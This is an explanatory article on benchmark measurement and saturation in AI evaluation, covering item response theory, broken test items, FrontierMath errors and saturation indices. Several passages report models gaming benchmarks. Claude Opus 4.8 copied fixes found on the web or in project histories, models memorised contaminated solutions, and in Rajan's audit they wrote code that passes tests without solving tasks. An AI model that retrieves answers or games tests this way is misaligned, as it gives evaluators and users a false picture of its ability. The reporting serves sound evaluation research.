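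A model's ECI score can also change, because Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, already had Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure. A two-point change matters little when comparing models from different years, but it is as large as the gap Lee found between Astra and Fable 5.1.

Counting single problems makes the magnification easy to see. On the same slope, one more correct answer out of the repaired Tier 4's 41 has the following effect:

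| Correct answers | Increase in estimated ECI |
|---|---|
| from 20 to 21 | 0.5 |
| from 35 to 36 | 1.0 |
| from 39 to 40 | 3.5 |
| from 40 to 41 | infinite |

The inverse formula gives Astra a capability of 40. If Astra had solved the one remaining problem in that run, the formula would have returned no number.

### How a limited number of questions restores the hard clip

The pattern in the last row of that table applies to tests in general. The expected score on an S-curve never reaches 100%, but observed scores often do, because a test-taker can't get a fraction of a question wrong.

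Suppose a test has n questions, all of difficulty D and slope a. The expected number of wrong answers is n ÷ (1 + e^(a(C − D))), which falls below one when a(C − D) exceeds ln(n − 1). This threshold is close to ln n for any test of reasonable length, and it is 6.2 for 500 questions.

| a(C − D) | Expected score | Expected wrong answers out of 500 | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 99.5% | 2.7 | 7% |
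| 6.2 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 7.2 | 99.93% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 8.2 | 99.97% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 10.2 | 99.996% | 0.02 | 98% |

The models in the last two rows are two units apart. Lower on the curve, the same distance separates a model that scores 50% from one that scores 88%. Near the ceiling, both models will probably score 100%. Their expected scores differ by less than 0.03 percentage points, but the smallest difference a 500-question test can register is 0.2 points.

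Making the test longer helps very little, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. Every tenfold increase raises the limit by 2.3 units, from 3.9 for 50 questions to 6.2 for 500 and 8.5 for 5,000.

If every question follows the old Tier 4 curve, with its slope of about 0.2 per ECI point, a test with ten times as many questions would reach about 11 ECI points further. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the extra questions would keep the test useful for about ten more months. A test of 41 problems would need 369 more. Writing 41 new problems that are 11 points harder would extend its reach equally, if someone can write them.

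### Perfect scores and infinite estimates

Psychologists and education researchers have a well-developed theory for this situation, called item response theory. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is the sigmoid of ability minus difficulty, so the S-curve describes each item rather than the benchmark as a whole.

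The standard way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) shows how a computer can find this value. For each item, the program subtracts the predicted probability of success from the observed result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then adds up the differences. It raises the ability estimate if the sum is positive, meaning the test-taker did better than predicted, lowers it if the sum is negative, and stops when the sum is zero.

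If all the answers are correct, each observed result is 1 and each predicted probability is below 1, so the sum stays above zero however high the estimate goes. The most probable ability is therefore infinite. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps will still print a number, but that number depends on how many steps it ran.

As under the hard clip, a perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, even though the estimate is infinite. With 41 items of difficulty zero and slope one, the chance of a perfect score is 14% for an ability of 3, 90% for an ability of 6 and 99.8% for an ability of 10. A perfect score therefore clearly favours 6 over 3 but hardly distinguishes 6 from 10. Instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the ceiling, as it did under the hard clip, the likelihood under the S-curve climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few units and is almost flat after that.

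Researchers who need a finite number have two common remedies. One is to add a prior, usually a normal distribution centred on average ability. Truong and Koyejo list such priors among the ways to fix the zero point of the scale, and a prior also keeps perfect scores finite by making extreme abilities improbable from the start. As with the hard clip, the result depends heavily on how wide the prior is. For a perfect score on the same 41 items, the most probable ability comes out as follows:

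| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated ability | Implied success rate on such items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 93.5% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

In the first row, the prior pulls the estimated success rate down to 93.5%. A test-taker with that rate would be expected to make between two and three mistakes on 41 items, but this one made none. Lowering the estimate this way is reasonable for a pupil from a school population that examiners know well, because many perfect papers are partly due to luck. It is harder to defend for a new AI model, because its developers built it to be better than the earlier models the prior is based on.

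The other remedy, the weighted likelihood estimate, doesn't need a population. Statisticians designed it to remove the average bias of maximum likelihood by multiplying the likelihood by a factor that favours abilities the test measures precisely. When all items are equally difficult, it is the same as the half-answer fix from the previous section and has the same weakness. It gives an ability of 4.4 for a perfect score on these 41 items, but that number reflects only the length of the test.

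Epoch AI avoids relying on such numbers when it calculates capability scores for individual fields like mathematics. It gives a model a score in a field only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks.

### Where to place the questions

Test theory measures the usefulness of an item by its information. For an item with slope a that a test-taker answers correctly with probability P, the information is

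information = a² × P(1 − P)

The information an item gives about ability is greatest when the chance of success is 50% and falls towards zero as success or failure becomes almost certain. A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. For equally difficult items, this standard error is the binomial error from earlier in the section.

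Designers can use the formula to decide how difficult their questions should be. Ihle and Bynke describe the choice for a benchmark of fixed size. If all questions have about the same difficulty, the benchmark measures models near that level very precisely and others poorly. If the difficulties vary widely, it covers many levels but has only a few useful questions at each. The table compares two tests of 100 questions, all with slope one. In one test every question has difficulty 0, and in the other the difficulties are evenly spaced from −6 to 6.

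| Ability of the model | Standard error, questions bunched at 0 | Standard error, questions spread from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

For a model of ability 0, the spread test would need three times as many questions to match the bunched test's precision. By ability 4, the bunched test is twice as imprecise as the spread one, and at 6 it is almost useless because a model at that level will usually answer all 100 questions correctly. Bunching questions around the pass mark makes sense for an examining board that only has to decide who passes, but following AI models over several years requires questions spread across a range of difficulty.

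The bunched test has a steep response curve, while the spread test has a shallow one that is nearly straight across most of its range. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly and says shallow ones can separate models over a wider range. A steep curve is attractive in the short run because a small improvement in a model produces a large jump in its score.

Spreading questions upwards is difficult in practice because designers can estimate a question's difficulty only from models that sometimes solve it. If every model fails, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, just as the best-fitting ability is infinite for a model with a perfect score. Ho and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this problem makes their method overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which almost all models scored near zero. Designers who want to leave room for future models therefore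 have to rely on judgement to estimate the difficulty of the questions that will matter most later.

### Evidence from 41,871 items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, examined how much room real benchmarks leave at the top. They gave 12 language models the 41,871 items of 11 well-known benchmarks, among them GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU (a test of general knowledge). Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were deliberately weak. The researchers then trained a pair of neural networks to predict which model would answer which item correctly. One network assigned each model an ability and the other assigned each item four properties, which they combined in this curve:

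P = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a(ability − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope, which Zhou and colleagues call discriminability. The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, and the feasibility d is the highest chance of success any model can have. When c is 0 and d is 1, the curve is the ordinary S-curve. The trained networks predicted about 80% of the answers correctly.

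Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. On an item with slope one and no guessing, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and most items were even easier than that for the best models. Zhou and colleagues also calculated each item's headroom, the steepness of its curve at the ability of the best model. An item of slope one has a steepness of 0.25 at its midpoint, while the scale on which they plot headroom ends at 0.025, a tenth of that.

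Steep items separate models sharply near their own difficulty but provide little information about models far above it. For a model three units above an item's difficulty, an item of slope 2 provides about 0.010 units of information, while one of slope 0.5 provides about 0.037. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fits this pattern, ranking second of the eleven benchmarks for discriminability and last for headroom. GPQA Diamond ranked last for discriminability and first for headroom. A benchmark can thus look excellent when researchers test it on a mixture of weak and strong models and still be nearly useless for comparing the strong ones.

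Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by selecting items in several ways and comparing the resulting rankings of the stronger models with a ranking from human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when there is no relation. Using all the items gave a tau of only 0.24. The 1,000 items with the highest discriminability gave 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them did not differ measurably. The 1,000 items with the most information gave 0.90.

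The gain is striking but comes from a very small comparison. The values are consistent with a ranking of seven models, which has 21 pairs. If so, the informative items put 20 pairs in the same order as the human voters did, compared with 13 for the full set. Zhou and colleagues also chose the items partly using answers from the same models they then ranked, so the selection might work less well for new models. Human voters may also prefer a model for its style, which has little to do with mathematics or science.

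The estimated item properties are also uncertain, because each question's four numbers come from only twelve right-or-wrong results. A question that all twelve models failed could be either very difficult or impossible to answer. Zhou and colleagues found low feasibility in GPQA Diamond and attributed such values mainly to vague or badly designed questions. But GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.0% on that benchmark, so most of its questions had a correct answer that a capable enough model could find. Some of the apparent ceiling in the questions was therefore a limit of the twelve models, and the true difficulties probably extend higher than the study suggests.

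## Where does a benchmark's ceiling lie, if not at 100 percent?

Other benchmarks do contain items on which better work doesn't raise the score. Wrong answer keys are one cause, but programming tasks have others. A task's tests may accept only one of several good solutions, or its description may leave out a requirement that the tests check. If enough items have such faults, they make scores level off below 100%, however much the models improve.

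### Sound items and broken ones

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's items is broken. A model succeeds on a proportion p of the sound items and passes a proportion q of the broken ones. Its score is

s = (1 − b)p + bq

A model that gets every sound item right has p = 1 and scores 1 − b + bq. If no honest attempt passes the broken items, q is zero and the effective ceiling is 1 − b. The ceiling is somewhat higher if honest work sometimes passes them, for example because the model guesses which of two readings the test-makers intended.

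| Share of broken items | Ceiling if q = 0 | Ceiling if q = 25% | Ceiling if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 15% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 85% |

An evaluator sees only s, and has to examine the items themselves to estimate b.

Broken items also affect what a rise in the score means. Once the leading models solve nearly every sound item, p has little room to grow, and most further gains have to come from q. The ranking at the top then depends on which model is best at passing broken items. A model can pass one by guessing luckily, remembering a published solution or looking one up, none of which the benchmark was built to measure.

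Some items have the opposite fault and accept wrong work. They let weak models score too high but don't lower the ceiling. In the formula, they count as broken items with q close to 1.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report or request that programmers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then run on the model's version. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

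OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to correct flaws in the original SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair. But the best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

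The engineers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that were missing from the description. For example, one task from the code-checking tool Pylint requires a diagram generator that reads type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality beyond what was described. The description of one task from the algebra package SymPy covers a single fault in a root-finding function, but the original programmer fixed three faults together, and the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

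The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors examined only tasks that a model had trouble with. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. Very few of the 362 unaudited tasks can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently. With b at 16.4% and q at zero, the effective ceiling is 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A slowdown so close to the ceiling is weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

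In practice q was above zero. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month rise in the record. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 added one after writing in its reasoning that such a parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

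A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing, but other cases are harder to excuse. Models train on public text and code that can include a benchmark's tasks and solutions, a problem known as contamination. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

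The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, so it stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, built SWE-Bench Pro in much the same way but with harder tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

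OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents worked inside each project's code to see whether the context made vague descriptions clear, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

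Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because whether a description is unfair or merely demanding is partly a matter of opinion. However, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task.

These figures create a puzzle. If 30% of the tasks reject correct work, an honest model can't score above 70%, yet the record was 80.3%. Even with perfect work on every sound task, the formula gives

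0.803 = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30q, so q = 0.34

The record model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, or about 75. It probably also failed some of the sound tasks, in which case it passed even more of the broken ones.

| Share of broken tasks | q needed if p = 100% | q needed if p = 95% | q needed if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 28% | 41% | 55% |
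| 30% (overall estimate) | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 42% | 52% | 62% |

Part of the answer is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The remaining broken tasks, which were unfair to good solutions, make up 24.7% of the benchmark by the engineers' labels and 23.3% by the agents'.

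Datacurve, a company that also audited SWE-Bench Pro, found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24.0% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to Machine Herald (2026). The close match with OpenAI's results is partly luck, because Datacurve measured verdicts on solutions while OpenAI counted tasks. Still, all three figures imply an effective ceiling of about 76%. The record is four points above that ceiling, and further above what an imperfect model should have scored.

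Tests may be lenient more often than OpenAI's reviewers noticed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models try to write code that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed with code that behaved differently from the official fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, or 21.8% counting only differences in situations that the task description mentions.

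A deliberate attack finds weaknesses that an ordinary attempt would rarely hit. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from a different collection of programming tasks. All the solutions had passed their tests and differed in wording from the official fix, but AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. At a rate like that, lenient tests would add a few points to a strong model's score. They could close the remaining gap on SWE-Bench Pro only if the model also solved nearly all the sound tasks.

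Guessing could account for some of the rest. A model may guess the function name that a strict test requires from the names of similar functions in the same project. This is a useful programming skill, and it would raise q without any dishonesty. Neither OpenAI nor Datacurve reports how often models do this.

Memorization looks like a weaker explanation for SWE-Bench Pro than it was for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's early 2026 contamination check found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Newer models may have memorized more, but they have also become good at finding fixes they haven't memorized.

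### Models that look up the answer

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set come from projects whose later versions are open to anyone, so a model with internet access can search for the corrected code. Sometimes it doesn't need the internet, because its copy of the project contains the full history of changes, including those made after the bug was reported.

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own coding models, measured how often this happens. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 57% of the attempts, the model found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

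Cursor then reran the test with the history removed and the internet blocked except for the sites needed to install standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer in about 400 of its successes, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks with the routes closed. It could apparently have passed most of those 400 tasks without copying a fix. A second run under stricter conditions therefore gives a better estimate of how much cheating raised a model's score than a count of how often it cheated.

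The second run has weaknesses too. Blocking the internet also cuts a model off from documentation that a human programmer could read, so some of the 14 points may come from losing legitimate help. Cursor has a commercial reason to distrust public benchmarks, since it promotes its own, which uses private code. However, the worst result it published in the study was for its own model. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, because models tried to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers had also already begun removing later changes from the project histories, but Cursor used copies made before that fix.

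Closing these routes lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1%, which honest work could not explain on a test with a ceiling of about 76%, to 73.0%, which is just below that ceiling. The lower score may be close to the most that honest work can achieve, even though it is 27 points short of 100%. These routes probably also explain part of the 80.3% record, but how much depends on what the record model could access while it worked.

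Retrieval also changes how fast models seem to improve. Jain gives results for three successive versions of Claude Opus, all at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages.

| Model | Open conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

The score rises by almost 15 points over the two upgrades under open conditions, but by only about 6 under strict conditions, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the answers. The strict scores may understate the progress, since the gain of only 1.5 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 could mean that both models were approaching this test's effective ceiling, which nobody has estimated. OpenAI's GPT models generally showed smaller gaps between the two conditions than the latest Claude models did.

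### Errors in FrontierMath

Mathematics benchmarks can also have a ceiling below 100 percent, because their official answers can be wrong. Epoch AI keeps most of the FrontierMath problems secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent such errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time people had checked the flags, the share had grown to 42%. These figures appear in the changelog that Epoch AI published with the repaired version on 12 June.

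| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the original version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the repaired version | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as "small but critical". A mistake in one condition of a problem can change its answer. Epoch AI had already found a few such errors. In January 2026, it found a mistake in the wording of one of its public sample problems and noticed that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed. At the same time, it discovered a fault in the program that marked one of the Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of the ordinary GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. Because the test has only 48 problems, the correction raised each of their scores by about two percentage points.

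If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were in the private set of 48 and none of them could be passed, the old effective ceiling was about 60%. The record on that version was only 38%, but the errors still mattered because broken items lower scores at every level of ability. With 40% of the items broken and q at zero, a model that solves 63% of the sound problems scores 38%.

The faults also cast doubt on Epoch's October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. It now seems likely that many of the problems then unsolved had errors in the answer key that would have kept any model from scoring, which made the models look more limited than they were.

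Bogaart and colleagues report that all scores rose after the repair, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score in roughly the same way. A benchmark with many broken items can still rank models correctly while they are far below its ceiling, even though each percentage is too low.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73%, which would mean it went from 17 correct answers out of 48 to 30 out of 41. Epoch's repair of the benchmark can't fully explain the rise. Even if all 17 earlier correct answers were on problems that Epoch left unchanged, and GPT-5.5 then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have only 29. At least one of the new correct answers, and probably several, must have come from ordinary variation between runs or from a difference in how Epoch ran the model.

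The repaired Tier 4 has a much higher ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, so at least 40 of the 41 private problems now have official answers that a model can reach. A very high score is therefore evidence about the test as well as the model, as long as it was achieved without cheating.

### The same score at two dates

A response curve describes one version of a test under one set of conditions. Repairing items changes the version, and contamination and retrieval change how easily a model of a given capability can pass an item. As a result, the same score can reflect different levels of capability in different years.

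Both changes tend to make a chart of scores over time too steep. After a repair, the old scores are too low because the earlier models lost points to faults that no longer exist, and after contamination, the new scores are too high. A jump in scores may come from a repair, contamination, real progress, or some combination of these.

Rerunning the old models on the repaired test removes the first distortion. Epoch AI, for example, retested several recent models in November 2025 after giving them more tokens to work with. The second distortion is harder to remove. Evaluators can prevent a model from looking up answers, and Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such a setup, with no network access and no project history from after the original bug report. But they can't undo a model's training on a solution, so they need new, unpublished problems.

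Even on the same date, scores are hard to compare if they come from different harnesses, the software, tools and budget with which researchers run a model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tried to reproduce the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 50.5% with a bare command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own programming tool. CAIS had hidden the project histories and blocked the main code-hosting site after seeing models use both to find fixes. CAIS doesn't attribute the remaining three-point gap between its higher score and OpenAI's to any one cause.

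Comparing scores measured under different conditions can be badly misleading. In Cursor's results, Composer 2.5 scored 74.7% when it could look up the fixes, and Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% when it could not. A table listing those two numbers would put Composer slightly ahead. Under equal conditions, Opus leads by 12 points if both models can look up fixes and by 19 if neither can.

SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers have since repaired it too. Rajan reports that they corrected or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, about two thirds of the benchmark and more than twice the share that OpenAI had judged broken. The work took engineers 404 hours. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a wrong solution. A score of 80% on the new version would not mean the same as the 80.3% on the old one, and measuring the difference would require running the same model on both.

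## How can one tell that a benchmark has stopped separating the best models?

A benchmark no longer separates the leading models if the gaps between their scores are no larger than chance would produce. The height of the scores is a poor guide, because a benchmark's effective ceiling may be 76% or 98% and outsiders seldom know which. Developers may also stop publishing scores on a saturated benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the older MATH benchmark. Missing scores are weaker evidence than small gaps, because developers may drop a test for other reasons, such as its cost.

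### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps for 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnant if the scores are alike but still far from the ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. The paper's slides (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example.

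Their saturation index needs only the number of items n and the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅. The calculation begins with the noise in each score:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n^0.5)

This is the binomial standard error, except that n^0.5, the square root of n, takes the place of n. A test of 1,000 items therefore counts as if it had about 32. The gap between the two models is then divided by its own standard error:

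R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

Finally, R is converted into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a test of 1,000 items. How well the test appears to separate them depends heavily on the exponent used to convert the 1,000 items into an effective size.

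| Exponent | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | very low |

Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full sample size would give the largest tests tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation. But a large test does measure more precisely if its items are independent. Some discount is justified when they are not, which is often the case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions, whereas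 the index would treat it as having 98.

A better argument for the discount is that the first and fifth models are the extremes of a group, so their scores would differ by chance even if all five models were equally good. On the 1,000-item test, with independent errors, the gap between them would average about 1.8 points and would reach at least three points about one time in twenty. With the full sample size, a gap of 1.8 points gives an S of 0.07, or low saturation, even though the models are equally good. With the exponent 0.5, the same gap gives an S of 0.92.

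The discount gives the right answer in that case, but it can hide real differences. The next table recalculates the index with the full sample size for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S, exponent 0.5 | S, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
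| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

On TruthfulQA, the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models are four standard errors apart when the standard error is calculated from the full sample size. That is far more than chance would produce, yet the benchmark still counts as moderately saturated on the index.

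The five benchmarks are in the same order in both columns. Akhtar and colleagues defend the index in this way, by changing its settings and comparing the results for all 60 benchmarks.

| Change of setting | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that kept their level |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23% |
| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18% |
| Third model instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48% |

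They add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring level. The correlations support the ranking, but the last column shows that the labels depend on the settings. The index is good evidence that LiveBench is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but much weaker evidence that any particular benchmark is saturated.

The index also doesn't test the half of the definition that concerns the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at it, whatever its score. They interpret LiveBench, which has the highest index in the table but top scores of only about 79%, as a case of stagnation.

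The top score shows whether the best models are bunched at the maximum or below it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compares saturation with top scores by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one showed high saturation. Majumdar suggests that models cannot do better on them because the right answer depends partly on the reader's taste. Broken items or noisy grading could produce the same pattern.

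Other researchers use simpler measures, which also have limits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excludes four benchmarks because the normalised gap between the top and median models was below 0.05. *Benchmark^2* (2026) combines the overall spread of scores with the share of model pairs more than two points apart. Two points are one answer on a 50-item test and 200 answers on a 10,000-item test, so a fixed threshold means very different things on tests of different lengths. Both measures also include weaker models, so they can overstate how well a test separates the strongest ones.

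### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including 14 with very high saturation. If the exponent were 1, every saturation index would be lower, so the count of 29 could fall but not rise. The study's scores are also out of date. Its best GPQA Diamond result is 87.7%, compared with 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

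Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered many properties together. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually adapt their models to familiar tests. But models also improved over the same years, which would produce the same trend without such adaptation.

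The other consistent predictor was the number of items, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of this correlation comes from the formula for S. For any given gap between the first and fifth models, S is lower when n is larger, so a correlation would appear even if larger tests did not spread the models' scores further apart.

The study found that keeping test questions private gave no measurable protection, and Akhtar and Reuel list such protection among the myths about saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy has no effect. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Privacy guards against contamination, but a private benchmark can still saturate once models can solve its problems without having seen them.

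Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones. They were less saturated at a comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after years of use. However, the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and authorship. Experts may also write harder questions. Multilingual benchmarks were also less saturated than English-only ones, but mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

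### Comparing two models on the same items

A reader who wants to know whether one model is really better than another can do without an index. The most useful check is a paired comparison, which looks at how both models did on each item. Items that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. If model A alone solves b items and model B alone solves c, the gap in standard errors is approximately

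z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A z value above about 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the example with scores of 95% and 92% on 1,000 items, b − c is always 30, but b + c depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the failures are unrelated, A alone should solve about 76 items and B alone about 46, which gives a z of 2.7. If the models mostly fail the same items, the counts might be 40 and 10, which gives a z of 4.2. The second case is stronger evidence that A is better, although the scores are the same.

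When two equally good models differ on only a few items, each difference is like a coin toss. The chance that five differences all favour the same model is 1 in 16, and for six it is 1 in 32. A lead of five or fewer correct answers in a single run therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level. On MATH-500, the first and fifth models in the study scored 99.2% and 98.2%, which corresponds to 496 and 491 correct answers, so no paired test on one run of each could separate them. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra's lead of four answers on FrontierMath Tier 4.

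One can also check in advance whether a test has room left. On a 100-item test, a model with a true success rate of 95% fails about five items, so even a perfect successor would probably not beat it by a statistically significant margin. The test would need about 160 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the perfect model was better.

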